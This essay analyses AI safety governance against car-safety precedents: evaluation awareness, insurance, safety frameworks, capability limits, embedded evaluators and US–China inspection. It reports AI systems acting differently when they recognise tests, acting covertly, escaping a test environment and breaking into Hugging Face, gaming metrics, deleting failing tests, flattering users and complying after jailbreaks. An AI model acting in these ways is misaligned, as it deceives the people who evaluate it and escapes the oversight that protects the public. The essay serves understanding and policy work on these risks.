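*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. If shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for guessing. Models have since become much more capable, so the best may well now do better than people.

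A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it behaves differently in them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to stop acting covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also stated more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

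Models that can recognise a test are a harder problem than cars that were strong only on the driver's side. IIHS found that weakness by crash-testing the passenger side, and a car's structure could not change in response to the new test. Testers of AI models can keep their prompts secret, base scenarios on real conversations and examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it recognises a test. The last method generally needs access that only the developer can give, unless the weights are public.

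### Why insurers are cautious

Insurers have mostly been deciding how much AI risk to exclude from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Specialists, however, are offering cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, audits them against its own safety standard before arranging cover.

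That second approach could spread some practices the way IIHS spread better car structures. A business that wants to insure its customer-service agent has to show that the agent resists prompt injection and does not leak data, both of which its customers would want anyway.

Car insurers can predict next year's claims because most crashes are independent of each other. Suppose 10,000 companies each buy $1 million of AI cover, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of claiming all of it. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will nearly always be between $80 million and $120 million. If every company uses the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 billion bill. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs enough capital to pay that bill.

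Insurance also gives developers little reason to prevent the largest harms, because a policy pays only up to its limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth that much to society. With a $50 million policy, the insurer expects to pay only $5,000 a year, so it could not cut the premium by more than that for the safeguard. The developer would bear more of the cost if courts made it pay for damage above the policy limit, but only until it went bankrupt.

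Insurers also have few past claims to work from, and AI models change faster than claims arrive. Governments could require developers to carry much more insurance, as many do for nuclear plants. Insurers would then have a stronger reason to inspect developers, but governments would still have to decide who pays for damage above the new limit.

### The promises of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such a framework as a company's guidelines for when to test its models and how the results affect its decisions. The company names in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make and use biological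 weapons. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below their own thresholds.

Publication is easy to check, and at the end of 2025 the testing organisation METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were not on the list. Almost a year after the deadline, then, 60 percent of signatories had published a framework, while all the carmakers that signed the braking pledge had met it. Each AI company also set its own thresholds, whereas carmakers did not each write their own braking test.

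In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body close to the industry ministry. They promised to have safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and computer systems, be more open and support research on advanced risks. These practices overlap with those of American companies. But the signatories did not have to name a risk at which they would stop or publish a framework by a certain date, so outsiders cannot produce a count like the 12 out of 20. DeepSeek's failing grade in the July 2026 index suggests that signing did not make its safety work much more visible.

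The two lists of signatories overlapped very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed the Seoul promise, and OpenAI had not signed the Chinese text, so American and Chinese companies could not hold these rivals to a shared promise. The carmakers' pledge, by contrast, included almost all competing carmakers.

### How the promise to pause weakened

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing or releasing more dangerous models if its safeguards were not ready. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such a promise made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

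OpenAI had already changed its policy in April 2025 to let itself adjust its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause.

The companies' reasoning is self-interested, but it is consistent with what happened in the car industry. Carmakers that paid to fit automatic braking could advertise it, whereas an AI developer that pauses loses its lead and gives its customers nothing in return. If rivals continue, the world may get the dangerous model a few months later from a less careful company. Critics can fairly answer that Anthropic knew about its competitors in 2023, and that a safety promise is of little use if a company drops it when keeping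 it would hurt its business.

### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a joint promise by frontier developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result.

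OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next in a text. If p is the probability it gave to the one that came next, the loss L is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2.

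The measure is attractive because it is a number, and it has recently been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so other companies cannot yet compare their models on the same text.

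Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published its own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

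Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Companies could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

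*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but the auditor and the company might disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. The limit would also leave companies free to develop better training methods and hold them back, so a company that left the agreement could advance very quickly.

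They would still prefer the limit to no limit, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would provide more time and companies could amend it later. That is a sensible reason to start with an imperfect measure, and the braking pledge also began with a low pass mark. But a carmaker gained little by cheating on a feature its customers wanted, while an AI company that cheated on the limit could gain a lead over all its rivals.

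| Promise | Rivals covered | What outsiders can count | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking pledge, 2016 | Over 99 percent of the American market | Share of vehicles with automatic braking | Congress ordered a rule in 2021 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Published frameworks | California now requires frameworks from large developers |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 | 17 Chinese companies at first | Very little | Chinese AI rules, mostly about content |
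| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026 | Anthropic | Whether it paused, on its own judgement of the risk | California makes large developers follow their frameworks but lets them rewrite them |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 2026 | Open to all frontier developers | Perplexity, once companies agree on a text | None in the proposal |

Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Seoul commitments come closest to the braking pledge, but they produced documents. A joint promise to fit a particular safeguard, such as filters against biological weapons on every hosted model, would be easier to keep than a promise to stop, because companies would give up little and outsiders could test the safeguard.

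### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot check most of these promises from public information, so two companies have begun to give evaluators inside access. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

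In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce and Goodfire both study how models work internally. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

This access could solve several problems with ratings. An evaluator inside the company can examine models before release, check the training data for signs that someone has manipulated a perplexity score, and see how a model behaves when staff use it for real work. The evaluator could also notice if the company quietly lowered a threshold.

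Bank examiners, however, have legal authority, and a bank cannot choose who inspects it. METR and the others examine companies by agreement. The field is also small. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a study of why unwanted traits spread during training, has authors from Apollo, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such cooperation gives evaluators knowledge they could hardly get elsewhere, but makes publishing a damaging report about a co-author's employer more awkward.

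IIHS avoids this difficulty by buying cars and publishing what it finds without asking the maker. Evaluators can do much the same with Chinese open-weight models. Since 4 November, anyone with enough computing power has been able to test Kimi K3.1 Pro, examine its internal calculations and publish the results without Moonshot's permission. But evaluators can't see any stronger models Moonshot may be training now.

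## Whether shared standards and mutual recognition can work for AI

The vehicle forum in Geneva has American and Chinese members, is backed by treaties, and has technical texts that a laboratory can test against. No AI body has all of these. Standards committees and government institutes are writing some of the technical texts for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI. It has so far produced a plan for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents, but no safety requirement for any model.

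### The bodies that exist

SC 42, the AI committee with the widest membership, belongs to ISO and IEC, two private organisations that publish technical standards for products from screws to medical devices. It first met in Beijing in 2018. Each country's national standards body has one vote, so China and the United States take part on equal terms. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, is voluntary and sets out how a company should manage AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the company audits itself.

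*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) criticises the committee's pace. The committee typically revises a standard every five years, and five years ago ChatGPT was not yet public. It takes up only topics its members propose, and by 2024 standards bodies had worked mainly on terminology and general AI guidance rather than on the most capable models. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards, while UN vehicle rules are free to download.

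CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. But these standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring software, while general-purpose models fall under the code of practice. The committee writing the standards also missed its original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

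Government AI institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a founding member but has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several research institutions.

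In the network's first joint test, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, ability in several languages and a tendency to invent facts. A second exercise covered ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested whether AI agents leaked data, helped with fraud or could hack. The institutes were mainly trying to learn how to get comparable results, and they do not approve models.

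| | Vehicle forum | ISO/IEC committee | European standards bodies | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments | National standards bodies | Standards bodies of 34 European countries | Government institutes |
| United States and China | Both | Both | Neither has a vote | United States only |
| Legal force | Treaty duties, strongest under the 1958 Agreement | None unless a law adopts the standard | Following a listed norm counts as complying with the Act | None |
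| Main output | Vehicle rules and test procedures | Terminology, management and risk standards | Norms for high-risk uses | Joint tests and shared methods |

The 2024 paper on AI institutes suggests dividing the work among different groups. It describes a group that includes the United States and China as best suited to management and process standards, such as incident response plans. Allied governments could write safety thresholds for the most capable models, because their views on acceptable risk are closer. The driverless-car rules support this division. In June, the United States and China agreed on a text that sets out what a company must do and document but contains almost no numerical limits.

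### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side of the talks in 2026. In May he said he did not think China would be discussing AI if it were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to put American practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". China is unlikely to accept shared rules presented in those terms.

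In September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The Chinese commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

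Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

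The alert channel still lacks basic details. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that Bessent gave no start date. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The public therefore cannot tell whether the channel would require a warning about an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI models that had escaped a test broke into Hugging Face.

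Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the regional summit there that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

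Bessent said after the meeting that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The Chinese state news agency's account, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

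The dialogue's next round was due in November, but neither that account nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions a separate session. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Even the 1998 Agreement on vehicles requires more of governments than these talks have. A country that votes for a vehicle rule must start its own rule-making process and report on it every year. The Shenzhen understanding has no published text that a government could put into law.

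### The driverless-car duties applied to AI models

Because automated driving systems are so complex, the European Union requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document the vehicles' safety as well as pass tests. General-purpose AI models are even harder to test fully because they have so many uses. It therefore makes sense to ask whether each of the five main duties in the Geneva rules could apply to them.

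A management audit would be the easiest to copy. According to Sidley, the car rules require periodic internal and external audits covering development, production and use. An AI auditor could check who has the power to stop a training run, whether the company finished its safety tests before release, and whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring software. ISO/IEC 42001 already provides a basis for such audits, and Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025. An audit also covers what a company does with a model before selling it, which rules based on market access largely miss.

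The two fields may end up sharing this duty. A presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposes that carmakers have an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The AI management system would cover how they handle data and develop models.

A safety case is harder to transfer to AI because a car's safety case depends on limiting the conditions it covers. The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may drive, and can exclude snow or everywhere outside Phoenix. A general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent, since the same model may write a poem, advise a patient and control a company's servers within an hour.

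Developers can still make narrower claims about particular dangers. The simplest of several arguments researchers have proposed is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, even with expert help. To support a claim that its model cannot help a novice take over a power company's network, a developer would have to show that the model failed at the necessary steps, that the testers gave it good tools and enough attempts, and that further training by a customer would not enable it to succeed. Once a model can do those steps, the developer needs a different argument, usually that filters and monitoring will stop people from misusing it. That argument is difficult to make for a model people can download.

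The test-credibility duty requires carmakers to show that their simulations match real driving. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. A company might find that an agent never deletes files without permission in 10,000 test tasks, but does so in one of every 500 real tasks it samples. The tests would then not match real use. This comparison is more important for models that can recognise a test, because they may behave differently in one. The company can easily collect both numbers on its own servers, but behaviour that matters only in rare emergencies is harder to check.

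Vehicle authorities have not solved this problem either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left open how to set credibility levels and safety margins, and how to decide which authorities and laboratories were qualified to judge. AI regulators would be adopting a duty whose details vehicle experts are still working out.

Some AI laws already include incident reporting. The European Union requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and California generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The driverless-car guidance could help with the details, since it includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An AI version could require a report whenever an agent enters a computer system without its user's authorisation, even if it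 does no damage. The United States and China could use the same definition in their alert channel without sharing any models.

Recording is technically simple for models that run on a company's servers. An agent that produces 50 word fragments a second for a whole day writes about 4.3 million of them, or roughly 17 megabytes of plain text. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage, because some business customers pay for services that keep no record of their prompts. Recording would also have to cover much more than the few seconds around a car crash, since a computer break-in can take days. Sidley notes that the car rules protect recorded data from manipulation. An AI agent's log would likewise have to be stored where the agent could not change it.

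A developer of an open-weight model can have its management audited, write a safety case and test the model before release, but it cannot monitor incidents or record data on other people's computers. A shared rule that made all five duties compulsory would effectively ban releasing the weights of the models it covered, and Chinese developers in particular would oppose it. A more realistic rule could require stronger evidence before release instead of the two duties the developer cannot perform afterwards.

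### The missing careful driver

Driverless cars must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, shows one way to express this standard in numbers. When another car cuts in, the regulation's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity. Engineers can calculate which collisions this driver would avoid and check whether the automated car avoids them too.

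AI models do too many different jobs for one such comparison. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a competent and careful employee with the same instructions and access. A careful employee asked to fix a failing software test would not delete the test, and a court could recognise that an agent that deleted it had not acted as that employee would. The comparison is less useful when an agent does something no person could, such as running a thousand copies of itself overnight. It also does not cover what a model may tell a stranger who wants to make a weapon.

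Researchers have tested for that danger by comparing people who use a model with people who have only the internet. In a study that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students planned steps in creating a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the study's method is more useful today than its result.

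This baseline can also become more permissive over time. If four companies each release a model that gives dangerous help, each can argue that its own model adds little to what the other three already provide. The European code of practice similarly allows a company to compare a new model with an earlier one whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. That comparison works for small changes but does not show whether the earlier model was safe enough.

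OpenAI's recent proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people also uses humans as a reference, but it concerns ability more than careful behaviour. A shared rule could instead start with several narrow benchmarks, such as one for agents with access to computer networks and another for help with biology. Governments would then have to agree on each, much as they agreed on rules for braking before rules for driverless cars.

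### Recognising another country's evaluation

Even with an agreed benchmark, one government could accept another's evaluation only if their testers measured the same thing. AI test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. A laboratory that gives it one attempt will probably report a failure, while one that gives it 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of seeing at least one success. Both results can be correct, so an agreement would have to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools provided and how hard testers must try to get around the model's refusals.

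Countries would also have to trust each other's laboratories. Under an international arrangement that began in 2000, accreditation bodies in China, the United States and other countries accept each other's judgements of which laboratories are competent. But in 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, barred laboratories controlled by the Chinese government from testing electronics for American approval. Its officials estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of the electronics Americans used. If the United States will not accept measurements of consumer electronics, such as baby monitors, from laboratories the Chinese government controls, it is unlikely to accept their judgements of AI models.

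Mutual recognition already exists for computer security. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India but not China, accept each other's certificates for products such as smart cards and firewalls. They generally recognize only certificates that involve fairly basic scrutiny, and they can refuse those on national security grounds. Even allies still do their own checks on the most sensitive products. Allied countries could probably do something similar for AI models, but the arrangement gives little reason to expect that rivals could.

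The company does not want to hand over its model, and the laboratory does not want to reveal its test questions about weapons or let developers train on them. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a processor that runs a program in sealed memory and produces a signed record of which program it ran. The company loads the model, the laboratory loads the questions, and only the score comes out. The foreign authority must then trust the processor's designer, which for Chinese officials would often be an American chip company.

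An enclave also hides details that an authority may need. From a score of 81 percent, an authority cannot tell whether the model failed the other questions because it lacked knowledge or because the laboratory's software crashed. Authorities could agree to inspect a small sample of the answers, or let a third country's experts examine them all and report only whether the laboratory had done the work properly.

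### When the model changes after approval

A security certificate applies to one version of a product, but an AI company may change its model every few weeks. Governments addressed a similar problem with car software updates in UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Korea instead relied on American certificates that covered Tesla's hardware but not its later driving software.

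Under Regulation 156, an authority audits how a carmaker manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The carmaker can give approved software an identification number, which lets an inspector check what a car is running. Before each update, the carmaker must decide whether the change affects anything the authority approved. A new music player needs no further approval, but new braking software may. The carmaker must also protect the update from tampering, tell the owner about it and make sure the car stays safe if the installation fails.

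Much of this could apply to AI. A company could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if even one parameter does. It would also have to list the filters, instructions and tools used with the model, since a model with access to a bank account can do more damage than the same model in a chat window. An authority could then accept a foreign evaluation only for the listed combination of model, filters, instructions and tools.

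It is hard to decide which updates matter for safety. Changing a car's music player does not normally weaken its brakes, but training a model on one subject can change how it behaves on another. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. A company that tested only the model's code, because the training was about code, would have missed these answers.

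Ordinary updates can also go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then began withdrawing it three days later. The results of OpenAI's usual tests had looked good. An AI version of Regulation 156 should require companies to repeat a broad set of safety tests after any change to the model's parameters, not only after changes they consider relevant. This would be practical because most of the tests run automatically. The regulation should also require companies to keep the previous version ready to restore, as OpenAI did.

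Approvals would need an expiry date even for models that never change, because users may find better tools or instructions that let an old model do something its evaluators had thought impossible. By contrast, an approved car brake does not become more powerful when drivers find new ways to use it.

### Whether rivals can inspect each other

Many people doubt that the United States and China could share inspections. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mutual mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Bessent argues that keeping America's lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government further restricted Chinese access to chips, including chips rented abroad. A safety evaluation could also help an attacker, because a report on how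 testers got past a model's filters shows how to do it again.

These reasons make it very unlikely that either government will soon let the other's officials examine its unreleased models. They count less against shared definitions of an incident or common test methods, which need not reveal anything about a particular model. Inspectors also don't need permission to test models that anyone can download. In 2025 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's models itself. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. But Chinese officials have little reason to accept a score from a rival's institute, so a neutral laboratory would have to repeat the test.

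The driverless-car rules are the best recent evidence that rivals can write technical safety requirements together. American officials supported those rules while their transport department was describing "a race with China to out-innovate", as Sidley notes. But the United States has banned Chinese automated driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year, on national security grounds. The two countries agreed on what manufacturers should have to prove about a system's safety without agreeing to allow each other's systems into their markets. For AI, this supports shared duties more than mutual recognition.

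Arms control shows that secrecy alone does not make inspection impossible. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They could measure and in some cases scan what came out without seeing the whole design. AI inspectors would also need something physical to count, and an AI model, which can fit on a few hard drives, is harder to count than large missiles.

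In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed counting the chips used for large training runs and having them occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The company would keep a record of the training data and settings, and inspectors would later check some chips at random. To show that a fingerprint came from a declared training run, the company would repeat a short part of that run on a computer both sides trusted. If the results matched, the record would probably be genuine, and the inspectors would not have to remove the model or its data.

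The inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company used a fraction f of its chips for an undeclared run, a sample of n chips would catch at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For f = 1 percent and n = 300, that is 95 percent. The calculation assumes that every sampled chip from the undeclared run has stored a fingerprint and that the inspectors know about all the chips, so it does not cover smuggled chips in an unknown building.

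Shavit's method still needs development, and both governments would have to agree on the trusted computer. Inspectors could use the method to check how much training a company had done and whether it had followed declared rules, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data. They could not tell from the fingerprints whether the finished model would help someone attack a power grid, so they would still need an evaluation that both countries accepted.
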